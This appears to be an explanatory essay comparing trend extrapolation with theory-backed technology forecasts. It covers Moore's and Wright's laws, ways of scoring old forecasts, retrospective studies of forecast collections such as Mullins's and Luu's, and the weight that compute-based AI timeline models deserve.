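# Theory-backed technology forecasts versus trend extrapolation, and the weight AI timeline models deserve

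## What separates a theory-backed forecast from a trend extrapolation, and how is either scored?

Technology forecasting means predicting what people will be able to build, how well it will perform, what it will cost and when it will arrive. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern practice to 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Karman surveyed future military technology for the United States Army Air Forces. A long-range forecast can extend a quantity's measured past trend or rely on a theory of what makes that quantity change. Chip-making produced a famous example of each within a decade.

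In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) forecast the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost of each component. That number had roughly doubled every year. Moore drew a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He extended the line to 1975, which gave 65,000 components per chip, about a thousandfold rise. From his cost curves, he expected a component in 1970 to cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965.

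Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, started instead from the equations that govern a MOSFET, the type of transistor in digital chips. If an engineer divides every dimension of the transistor and its voltage by κ, and multiplies the concentration of added impurity atoms by κ, the current and capacitance each fall by a factor of κ. Switching delay varies as voltage times capacitance over current, so it also falls by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of κ², as does the area. Power per unit of area is therefore unchanged, so a chip can carry more and faster transistors without running hotter. The group built devices at κ = 5, and the measured curves matched the prediction closely.

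Moore's line came with a date, but Dennard's ratios don't specify the year in which a factory will manage a given κ. Moore's forecast would fail if the doubling stopped for any reason, while Dennard's would fail if one of its stated conditions no longer held, for instance if engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size.

### Kinds of forecast

*Trend extrapolation* forecasts a quantity from its own past values. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fitting a line or curve to the historical data, then extending it forward. A *theory-backed forecast* follows from a stated causal mechanism or physical law, not only from the quantity's past values. It is a *physical-theory forecast* if its premises are laws of physics, as with Dennard, and a *causal model* if equations link the outcome to driving factors such as spending,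 production or emissions. The National Research Council compares a causal model to the equations for a physical phenomenon, but adds that no theory of social and economic change exists to support it. A *feasibility forecast* claims that something can be built under known physical law, with or without a date.

*Expert judgement* rests on what a specialist or a panel believes. A physicist who names 2040 for the first commercial fusion plant may know every relevant equation without having derived the date from any of them. A fair test of whether a forecast is theory-backed is whether a second person could reproduce the number from the stated premises. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed after the Second World War, polls experts anonymously in several rounds and shows them a summary of each other's answers. The answers tend to converge, but agreement doesn't show that they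 were derived from theory. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, even though the field draws heavily on physics.

The categories overlap, and Moore's article fits two of them. He read 65,000 components off his trend line, then checked that this was possible. Existing methods could place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already an inch or more across. He also argued that heat would not prevent it. Dennard's ratios give a dated forecast only when combined with an estimate of how fast line widths will shrink, and the obvious source for that estimate is the past trend. Choosing a curve also involves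 some theory, because early data often fit both an exponential, which has no ceiling, and an S-curve, which has one. It is therefore more informative to ask which steps of a forecast come from theory than whether the whole forecast does.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law applies to any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀ · exp(μt)

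Here p₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years elapsed, and μ is the annual rate of change, which is negative when the technology improves. Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.50 for transistors. Since exp(−0.50) is about 0.61, the cost falls by 39 percent a year and by a factor of nearly 150 in ten years. For solar modules μ is −0.10, so the cost falls by about 63 percent in a decade. For American milk μ is −0.02. The formula doesn't model why costs change; it uses time as a proxy for whatever engineers, investors and buyers were doing.

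Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. It relates cost to cumulative production instead of time, with cost falling by a roughly constant percentage each time the production total doubles.

p = a · x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets the speed of the decline. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so with b = 0.32 every doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, give the usual interpretation, "learning by doing", in which an industry learns more as it makes more.

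Wright's law is a fitted curve, even though it names a cause as a theory would, because the number b comes from past data just as μ does. That cause may also be wrong. If lower prices bring in more buyers, falling costs drive production, not the reverse. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, chose the name "Wright's law" partly to stay neutral on the mechanism.

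Historical cost data are poor evidence for choosing between Wright's law and Moore's law, for a reason Devendra Sahal worked out in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, so that x = x₀ · exp(gt), then Wright's law makes cost a constant times exp(−bgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −bg. If b is 0.32 and g is 0.30, μ is about −0.10, the same as for solar modules, and nobody could tell from the cost data which law was at work. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies they studied.

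The two laws give different forecasts when production departs from its trend. If a government pays for a large extra order of solar modules, Wright's law implies cheaper modules sooner, while Moore's law implies no difference. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law works just as well for business as usual, but that Wright's law can inform policy, provided that experience really does lower cost. To forecast cost in a given year with Wright's law, a forecaster must first predict production. In their tests, Lafond and colleagues instead used the actual later production figures, which is common practice in the field but makes the task easier than a real forecast.

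### Possibility, level and date

A forecast can state that something is possible, what level a quantity will reach, or when an event will happen. Moore did all three when he predicted that a circuit would have 65,000 components in 1975 and that one this large would fit on a single wafer. He could have been right about the wafer and wrong about the year.

A claim that something is possible, with no date attached, can hardly be proved wrong, because its defenders can always ask for more time. Forecasters sometimes mix such claims with other kinds. The National Research Council recounts that a 1964 RAND survey asked experts for breakthroughs they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, which combined a wish, a possibility and a deadline in one question. Anyone who scores the answers has to decide what the experts were asserting.

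Given a trend, a forecaster can convert a predicted level into a predicted date, or the reverse. Under Moore's law, the cost reaches a target p* after ln(p*/p₀)/μ years. A tenfold fall takes 23 years at μ = −0.10 and 29 years at μ = −0.08, so a 20% error in the slope moves the date by six years. For a fast technology, the same 20% error, −0.40 instead of −0.50, moves the date by just over one year. A forecaster of slow technologies will therefore score worse on dates than an equally skilled forecaster of fast ones.

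### Scoring

The National Research Council argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, and that it doesn't strictly need to be accurate. This standard is reasonable for a planner, but no one can observe what people would have decided without the forecast. So most scoring of old forecasts uses accuracy instead, which can be measured in several ways.

Suppose someone in 1990 predicts an event for 2010, and it happens in 2013. The forecast is a hit if the scorer uses a *tolerance window* of five years either way, but a miss if the window is two years. A hit rate therefore means little unless the window is known. A fixed window also does not suit all forecasts equally, because five years is generous for a forecast three years ahead but strict for one fifty years ahead.

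*Temporal error* is the number of years between an event's forecast date and its actual date, three in this example. It keeps information that scoring by a window discards. If one event comes ten years early and another ten years late, the average signed error is zero, but the average absolute error is ten years. If an event forecast for 2010 had still not happened by 2026, the error is at least sixteen years, and leaving such cases out makes optimistic forecasts look more accurate than they were.

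A *hindcast* applies a method to data up to some past date and scores it on what followed. A researcher might fit Moore's law to a product's prices from 1980 to 1985, forecast $30 for 1995, and find that the true price was $10. Researchers usually score the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual price, so that a forecast three times too high and one three times too low count as equally bad. Hindcasts are plentiful. Farmer and Lafond obtained 6,391 from 53 technologies, at horizons of up to twenty years. Hindsight can still affect the choice of cases. They began with 66 technologies and kept those with a statistically significant improvement over the full record, which no forecaster at the start of the record could have known. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They report that the basic results do not depend on which series they include.

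For forecasts in the form of probabilities the measure is *calibration*. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70 percent, about seven in ten should happen. One event cannot show this either way, because things with a 30 percent chance happen quite often. Trend forecasts can carry probabilities as well. In the simplest version of Farmer and Lafond's model, the squared logarithmic error τ years ahead should average

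K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K measures the year-to-year noise and m is the number of past yearly changes that went into the estimate of the trend. The term τ stands for random shocks that pile up, and τ²/m for error in the slope. For transistors K is 0.24, so a ten-year forecast from five past changes has a typical error of a factor of 3.7 in either direction; with 37 past changes the factor is 2.4. A researcher can then check whether the real errors spread as widely as the formula implies.

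These measures need a *baseline*, a simple forecast such as no change or a straight-line trend, to show whether a method was worth the extra effort. Suppose a product costs $100, an elaborate causal model predicts a price of $40 in ten years, and the price turns out to be $50. The model did much better than a forecast of no change, but if the straight-line trend gave a forecast of $52, the model's theory added nothing in this case. Without the trend forecast for comparison, the model's prediction would have looked like a success for theory.

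### Compute and AI timelines

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people also use the word for the speed of chips or for the chips themselves. *Effective compute* multiplies the amount of calculation by the gain from better algorithms, which puts both kinds of progress on one scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4 as an example. Training compute rose about 10,000-fold between them, and four years of threefold annual algorithmic gains add a factor of about 80, so effective compute rose roughly 800,000-fold.

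An *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability. That level must be defined clearly enough to check later. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* criticises the usual target, artificial general intelligence, as vague. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* uses a more specific milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, one forecaster's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

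Compute-based timelines extrapolate the growth of effective compute from past data, but they also need an estimate of how much effective compute human-level ability requires, which past data do not directly show. Different estimates give different dates even when the extrapolation is the same. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a requirement of a thousand times today's level puts the date three years off, and a requirement of a billion times puts it nine years off. The AI Futures Project originally set the requirement from measurements of AI's *time horizon* in coding, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) names two main uncertainties behind timelines: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to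 the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

The ambiguity between Moore's law and Wright's law also arises for algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that algorithms improve exponentially over time, and estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that the gain depends on scale. Compared with the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the older LSTM network needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy performance threshold and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The models tested were tiny by current standards, so the figures for large systems are extrapolations. But if the finding holds, part of the apparently steady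 progress in algorithms is a by-product of growing compute. A slowdown in spending on chips would then slow algorithmic progress too, whereas if algorithms improve simply with time, they would keep improving at the old pace.

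## What have scorings of old forecast collections found?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored the list and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. Scoring a complete list gives better evidence than quoting only the predictions that suit one side, as people usually do when they argue about forecasting. Only a handful of researchers have scored complete lists of long-range technology forecasts. The hit rates they found range from 14 to 76 percent, and much of that spread comes from different definitions of a hit.

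*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, by Muehlhauser (2016) of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes Albright's procedure. Eight experts from industry and universities independently graded each innovation on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred did. The best grades went to cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The worst went to human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power, and inexpensive missile defence. The experts disagreed greatly about how many of the innovations had occurred, and they agreed least on loosely worded entries, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

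It is hard to say whether 45 percent is a good score, because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations. It does look poor next to the confidence of Kahn and Wiener, who wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, on which they would have taken even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so Muehlhauser infers that they put every item on the main list above 83 percent. If so, they were badly overconfident. The inference is not certain, since they also denied in the book that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

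### Forecasts about computing scored best

Albright sorted the hundred innovations into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in each of the other fields. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but they could not explain why from their data.

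The pattern appears again in military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the equipment armies would have by 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of the forecasts, grading them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The 38 forecasts about sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 if a half-true forecast counts as correct, and p = 0.035 if it does not).

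The capabilities of computing and communication equipment were already rising steadily in 1967, and its costs were falling. Albright argues that these trends explain the success of the computing forecasts, because they made accurate long-term forecasting possible. If he is right, the finding favours trend extrapolation, at least in fields that have a steady trend to extend. But his study did not test this explanation. A test would require knowing which of the hundred forecasts Kahn and Wiener had based on trends, or comparing their forecasts with forecasts of the same innovations by people who ignored the trends.

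The high scores in computing also have a simpler explanation, which requires very little skill from the forecaster. At the rate that Farmer and Lafond estimate for transistors, costs fall by a factor of about 15 million in 33 years. Almost any application held back by the price of electronics would become affordable in that time. A forecaster who knew the direction of the trend but not its slope could have listed a dozen uses for computers and been right about most of them. The forecast "Pervasive business use of computers", for example, doesn't include a quantity. High scores in computing therefore show that a strong trend makes this sort of forecast easy, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could have used the trend to predict the year.

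Part of the gap in the military data comes from how Kott and Perconti built their list. They merged similar forecasts from different authors but kept opposing ones. For example, one author expected a high-power laser on a combat aircraft by 2020, and another expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Such a pair will average about 0.5 however predictable the technology is, because one forecast has to be roughly right and the other roughly wrong. This pair and a similar one about electromagnetic guns make up four of the nine forecasts about direct-fire weapons, the category with the lowest average, 0.50. But opposing pairs in that category don't explain the whole gap, since the other physical categories, at 0.66 to 0.75, still fall below the information categories, at 0.81 to 0.95.

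### How the definition of a hit changes the score

Kott and Perconti report an overall accuracy of 0.76 for military forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. Fye and colleagues had earlier found success rates of 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones. The forecasts were scored on different questions in the two studies, so the gap between the results doesn't show that military forecasters are five times as good as everyone else.

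Kott and Perconti scored a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, any developed country had the technology as a tested prototype, in experimental use, or on sale. Fye and colleagues instead required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's span on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 spans 24 years, so this rule allows about seven years each way, from 2013 to 2027. If the technology arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it was fifteen years off. If it arrived in 2025, the verdicts would be reversed. Kott and Perconti's 0.76 therefore mostly measures whether forecasters picked technologies that would arrive by the deadline, while Fye and colleagues' 14 percent measures whether they got the timing right.

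Kott and Perconti also tried looser measures. Accuracy rises to 81 percent if forecasts that were at least half true count as correct, and to 89 percent if the count includes every forecast that pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. The 89 percent measure is too generous to be very useful, because a forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 would pass it.

Other choices in the study affect the score in ways that are harder to gauge. Kott and Perconti removed the caveats from the forecasts, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available", which probably made some forecasters look less accurate than they were. On the other hand, the list includes near-certainties, such as the wide use of computers on the battlefield. The graders made their assessments about two years before the 2020 deadline and worked for the army whose field they were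 judging. The study also did not count important technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee, which Kott and Perconti consider its most serious limitation.

The study doesn't report a separate score for its largest source, a book by Michael O'Hanlon that supplied 33 forecasts. O'Hanlon worked from his own analysis of the science behind each technology, so a score for his theory-backed forecasts would have given a rough idea of whether scientific analysis helped. The other sources included a magazine survey, a think-tank report, an army study and a novel. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare authors, partly because it would be unfair to judge a novelist on accuracy.

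Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods and found that, of nine attributes, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened eventually. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when. This is plausible, since a specialist may know that a design will work without knowing who will pay for it. But the experts and the trend analysts forecast different events, and the experts may have chosen ones that were more likely to happen.

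That article is based on a project the Tauri Group carried out for the US Department of Defense. The project began with 310 verified forecasts. A 2012 extension drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. These counts come from New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), which retells the 2012 results and adds no newly scored forecasts.

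### Trend analysis against models

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) comes closest to directly comparing trend extrapolation with theory. Open Philanthropy commissioned Carie Mullins, who had worked on the Defense Department project, to repeat it for forecasts at least ten years ahead, on subjects that included population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents from 1964 to 2000. One contained no forecasts of its own. The other 16 contained 769, of which 761 were specific enough to assess, and Mullins's team managed to check 435. The team again counted a forecast as a hit if the event missed the predicted year, in either direction, by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. If the forecast gave a range of years, any year in the range counted.

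For the statistical tests, Mullins removed twelve forecasts that were off by more than 23 years, which left 423. All twelve were misses, so removing them slightly raised the hit rates. The table shows the methods with enough forecasts to compare. "Models" are systems of equations, "gaming and scenarios" means working through imagined futures, and "expert sourcing" means asking specialists. The last column covers only events that eventually happened.

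| Method | Hits | Hit rate | Mean temporal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 78 | 49% | 5.41 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 36 | 42% | 7.30 years |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% | 5.02 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% | 6.74 years |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 58 | 17% | 10.05 years |

Quantitative trend analysis beat models by about 10 percentage points. Mullins tested the difference and got p = 0.10. In other words, if the two methods were equally good, trends would still come out ahead by this much about one time in ten. An interval is more informative than the p-value here. The standard error of the difference is

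√(0.487 × 0.513 / 78 + 0.383 × 0.617 / 107) ≈ 0.074

so the 95 percent interval is 10.4 ± 14.4 points, or from about −4 to +25. Trend analysis could be much better than models, and it could also be slightly worse.

Even this wide interval is too narrow, because the formula treats every forecast as an independent trial. Forty of the trend forecasts come from a single United Nations study of urban and rural population. If the study got the growth of cities wrong, many of its forecasts would fail together. The data also contain near-duplicates. One NASA document predicted that imaging devices on Earth satellites would be able to return at least 10¹³ bits a day in 2000, then predicted a few pages later that at least one satellite would do so. Mullins's team scored both as misses, so a single mistake counted twice.

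The trend advantage also depends on a single document. NASA's 1975 *Outlook for Space* contained only 28 trend forecasts but accounted for 19 of the 38 trend hits. The other two trend documents, the United Nations population study and a Food and Agriculture Organization report, scored 17 of 40 and 2 of 10. Together they scored 19 of 50, or 38 percent, the same rate as the models.

The NASA volume may have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with extrapolation. It covered information management, a kind of technology on which forecasters scored well in every other collection too. Each forecast came from someone researching the technology in question, so the effects of specialist knowledge and trend-fitting can't be separated. The scoring may also have been lenient. Mullins's team recorded how much interpretation they needed to decide whether a forecast had come true, and 79 percent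 of the forecasts in this volume needed a moderate amount, a higher share than in any other document.

Fye and colleagues found a hit rate of 14 percent for technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, while Mullins, using the same 30 percent rule, found 37 percent for technology (47 of 128). Two NASA documents help explain the difference, since they supplied 65 of Mullins's technology forecasts and 34 of the hits. Without them, the hit rate falls to 21 percent (13 of 63), much closer to Fye's figure. Including or excluding a few documents can evidently change the result by more than the gap between trends and models.

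Subject matter also skews the comparison in favor of trend analysis. Forecasts of the economy did worst, with a hit rate of 18 percent against 38 percent for everything else, and they made up about a third of the model forecasts but only about a ninth of the trend forecasts. If every method scored exactly 18 percent on economic questions and 38 percent on others, this difference alone would put trend analysis about four points ahead of models.

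The temporal errors lean slightly the other way, with models closer by 0.4 years. Mullins reports strong statistical evidence that this difference is real, but the test is faulty. Mullins estimates the average error at 3.76 to 6.27 years for models and 4.25 to 6.58 years for trends, then subtracts the lower end of the trend interval from the lower end of the model interval, and does the same with the upper ends, which gives −0.49 to −0.31. Because that range excludes zero, Mullins concludes that models are more accurate. But the original intervals overlap almost completely. The average error for models could be at the bottom of its interval while the average for trends is at the top, or the reverse, so the difference could be anywhere from −2.8 to +2.0 years. A standard test in the report's appendix found no difference (p = 0.996), although Mullins draws no conclusion from it because the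 data do not meet its assumptions.

The temporal errors also leave out events that had not happened by the time of the check, so they understate how optimistic the forecasts were. Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but this holds only for events that occurred. NASA's 1976 document predicted that by 2000 a space crew could live on fully recycled air, water and food. That had not happened by 2018, so the average error excludes this forecast.

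Above all, the "models" in this study poorly represent theory-backed technology forecasts. They come from five documents: *The Limits to Growth*, *Mankind at the Turning Point*, *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, and two studies of the world economy for the United Nations. These are causal models of population, production and resources. Their equations rest on assumptions about how societies behave, and none derives a device's performance from physical law, as Dennard did for transistors. The collection does include the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on climate physics, but Mullins classified its forecasts under scenarios and source analysis. Her rules also exclude forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", on the grounds that they can't be verified. This rule removed few forecasts, but a test of causal reasoning would need statements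 of that kind.

The expert-sourcing result has a similarly narrow base. Nearly all of it comes from one document, the 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, which used an early form of the Delphi method. About half of the respondents had no connection with RAND, and the questions ranged from weather forecasting to weapons. The low score of 17 percent reflects one early exercise and its wording. For example, one forecast was for a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. Mullins's team noted that the bazooka, which fits the description, had been in use since 1942. The experts presumably meant something else, but it is no longer possible to tell what.

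Expert forecasts in the RAND study also did badly at predicting whether events would happen. In the trimmed sample, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts (33 percent) had come true by the time of the check, compared with 67 percent for quantitative trends and 59 percent for models. Fye and colleagues found the opposite, which suggests that whether experts are better at predicting if an event will happen, and trends at predicting when, depends on which experts and events a study includes.

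### Did the methods beat a guess?

Mullins's statistics do not show her first key finding, that every method was more accurate than an uninformed guess. She estimated that a random guess would be right 21 percent of the time, and her test assumed that each method was at least that accurate. It would reject this assumption only if a method had done too badly for bad luck to explain. No method had, and she concluded from this that all of them beat guessing.

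But failing to show that a method is worse than guessing does not show that it is better. Expert sourcing passed the test even though it was right only 17 percent of the time, which is below the guess rate. Source analysis, a small category with one hit in eight, also passed.

The correct test starts from the opposite assumption, that a method is no better than guessing, and calculates how likely it would be to get so many hits by luck. Quantitative trend analysis had 38 hits, where guessing would give about 16, and models had 41, where guessing would give 22. Both results would be very unlikely by luck. Gaming and scenarios had 40 hits against an expected 27, which would happen by luck less than one time in a hundred. Expert sourcing had 10 against an expected 12, so there is no sign that it beat guessing.

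These results depend on the 21 percent guess rate. Mullins assumed that each event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, and that forecasts were equally likely to span any number of years from 1 to 36. With a 30 percent tolerance, a forecast that spans t years has a window 1 + 0.6t years wide. The average window is then about 12 years, and 12 divided by 59 gives roughly 21 percent. However, the study only accepted forecasts at least ten years ahead. For spans of 10 to 36 years, the average window is nearly 15 years, which raises the guess rate to 25 percent. At that rate, luck would match the score for gaming and scenarios about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence for that method becomes doubtful, but the results for trends and models still hold.

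Some forecasts had even wider windows. NASA predicted that at some time between 1975 and 2000 the US space programme would collect more data in space than it had in 1974. Any year in that range counted as a hit, which gives a random guess a 42 percent chance under the same assumptions. But the forecast was almost certain to come true, because any growth would fulfil it.

That example shows why a random date is a weak baseline. Anyone asked about population or data volumes in 1975 could have looked at recent figures and assumed they would keep rising. A comparison with random dates can't show whether a forecaster did better than that. Muehlhauser (2019) says in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he does not find the random-guess models convincing in either Mullins's study or the one by Fye and colleagues.

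An older medical study had a clearer benchmark. According to Kott and Perconti, researchers in 1981 took 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions proved correct. Each question had only two answers, so a reasonable comparison is coin-tossing, which would do at least this well about 5 percent of the time. Eighteen questions are too few to support much of a conclusion.

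### Why the exercises say so little about method

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from these studies how far a grant-maker should trust long-range forecasts. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them, and gave seven reasons:

- Many forecasts are too vague to judge.
- Even for precise forecasts, the data needed to check them may not exist.
- Forecasters rarely state how confident they are in numbers.
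- There is usually no baseline to show how hard the questions were.
- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.
- Few studies can show what caused one forecast to be more accurate than another.
- Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts that people want to make now.

The biggest problems for comparing trends with theory are the lack of a baseline and the difficulty of isolating causes. Each document in Mullins's collection used its own method on its own subjects. For example, United Nations demographers forecast cities, while NASA forecast satellites. If one group scores higher, the reason could be the method, the subject, the forecasters' skill or the wording. More documents of the same kind would narrow the statistical interval but would not separate these explanations.

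Vague wording and missing data probably affect some methods more than others, which makes the methods harder to compare. Methods that work with numbers tend to produce forecasts that can be checked. Muehlhauser's examples of checkable forecasts include a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million by 2000 and an average fuel efficiency of 27 to 29 miles per gallon for American cars. His examples of vague ones, mostly from the RAND study, include "reliable" weather forecasts and "high-IQ machines". Mullins's team verified only 57 percent of the assessable forecasts, and the number of failures among the rest is unknown. Even numerical forecasts can be hard to check. One said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, and the team had to estimate the true figure from sources that covered other years.

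Nobody can check the calibration of forecasts that don't state probabilities. Mullins's rules treat every "likely" or "probably" statement as a definite prediction and discard statements with "may" or "could". Cautious model-based forecasts, worded to reflect real uncertainty, could therefore have the same hit rate as reckless trend extrapolations.

Weak incentives affect the overall level of accuracy more than the comparison between methods. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent long-range studies had ever checked them afterward. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), written from the futurists' side, gives some reasons. Many forecasts belong to the client and stay private, and clients act on them soon after receiving them, so there is little reward for checking them decades later. Doubts about relevance to present-day forecasts likewise affect how to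 apply the results, whichever method comes out ahead.

Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting avoids many of these faults. He asked large numbers of experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers, recorded their probabilities and planned from the start to score them. But the questions concerned matters such as elections and defence spending, and most of the results he published in 2005 covered five years or less. Muehlhauser would ideally like a series of experiments that test several forecasting methods on the same long-range questions, with the scoring planned in advance, but each experiment would take at least ten years to produce a result. For quantities with a long enough record, researchers can avoid the wait by using hindcasts that fit a trend line and a causal model to the same early data.

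## Do forecasters who know a field beat those who extend big trends?

Hindcasts need a quantity measured for decades, but many famous forecasts concern other things, such as what people will do with computers or whether robots will work in homes. In 2022, Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded old forecasts of this kind and looked for what the successful forecasters had in common. To avoid picking people who suited his conclusion, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He dropped six of the fourteen names, mostly because he found little to grade. Five of the other eight had made predictions too vague, too few or too distant for a useful score.

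Of the remaining three forecasters' predictions, Luu judged 7 percent correct for the inventor Ray Kurzweil (4 of 59), 10 percent for the business author Patrick Dixon, and 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku. He graded the predictions as written, so if one joined several claims with "and", all of them had to be true. He skipped statements that something "may" happen. But he gave credit when a prediction came true for a different reason than the forecaster gave.

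The list had no successes to compare with the failures, so Luu added forecasters he remembered as having been right. The easiest to compare is Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, who in 2004 published nine predictions about computing, mostly five to ten years ahead. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9.

Luu argues that the poor forecasters did badly because they applied one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, to every subject and knew each subject only superficially. The better ones understood in detail how their field worked and reviewed their mistakes.

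Luu's main example is computer chips. Around 2000 Kurzweil argued that computing was improving at a double exponential rate, meaning that the growth rate was itself rising. According to Luu, the curve bent upward partly because Kurzweil included a very old point from before silicon chips, and partly because chipmakers were briefly racing to beat the industry's published roadmap, using methods that engineers did not expect to last. Engineers also expected the benefits that Dennard had described to run out, and delays in the wires between transistors to start limiting processors. Transistors could then keep shrinking on schedule while programs sped up more slowly than before. The slowdown had not happened yet, so the curve didn't show it, but Luu says that undergraduate courses already taught the reasons to expect it.

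If Luu is right, people who knew the mechanism had warning of a break in the trend before it appeared in the data. But he relies partly on his own memory of the roadmaps and doesn't cite a dated forecast by an engineer that anyone could score. Kaku's record also shows that such a warning is not enough. He foresaw that the usual way of printing chips would reach its limits, but he got the timing wrong and expected optical, molecular or DNA computers to take over. He thought the microprocessor would be obsolete by 2020.

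### Were the big trends to blame?

Some of the worst predictions in Luu's collection came from ignoring the measured trend. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Life expectancy since 1950 had followed roughly a straight line that was starting to flatten. Extending that line would have given a much better forecast than Kurzweil's.

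Dixon went wrong at a different step, when he guessed how households would respond to falling prices. He extrapolated the price of phone lines and was roughly right that they would get cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead.

The better forecasters used trends too. Yegge said he based his 2004 predictions on trends he had noticed in his reading. Dixon, who scored highest of the three futurists, also relied on existing trends and exaggerated them less than the others. Luu's cases are therefore weak evidence against trend extrapolation itself, but better evidence against using one trend to forecast everything else.

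### How fair is the comparison?

Chance alone can't explain the gap between Yegge and Kurzweil. Yegge scored 50 percent on only nine predictions, so his true rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 77 percent, but Kurzweil's score of 4 out of 59 puts his true rate between about 3 and 16 percent.

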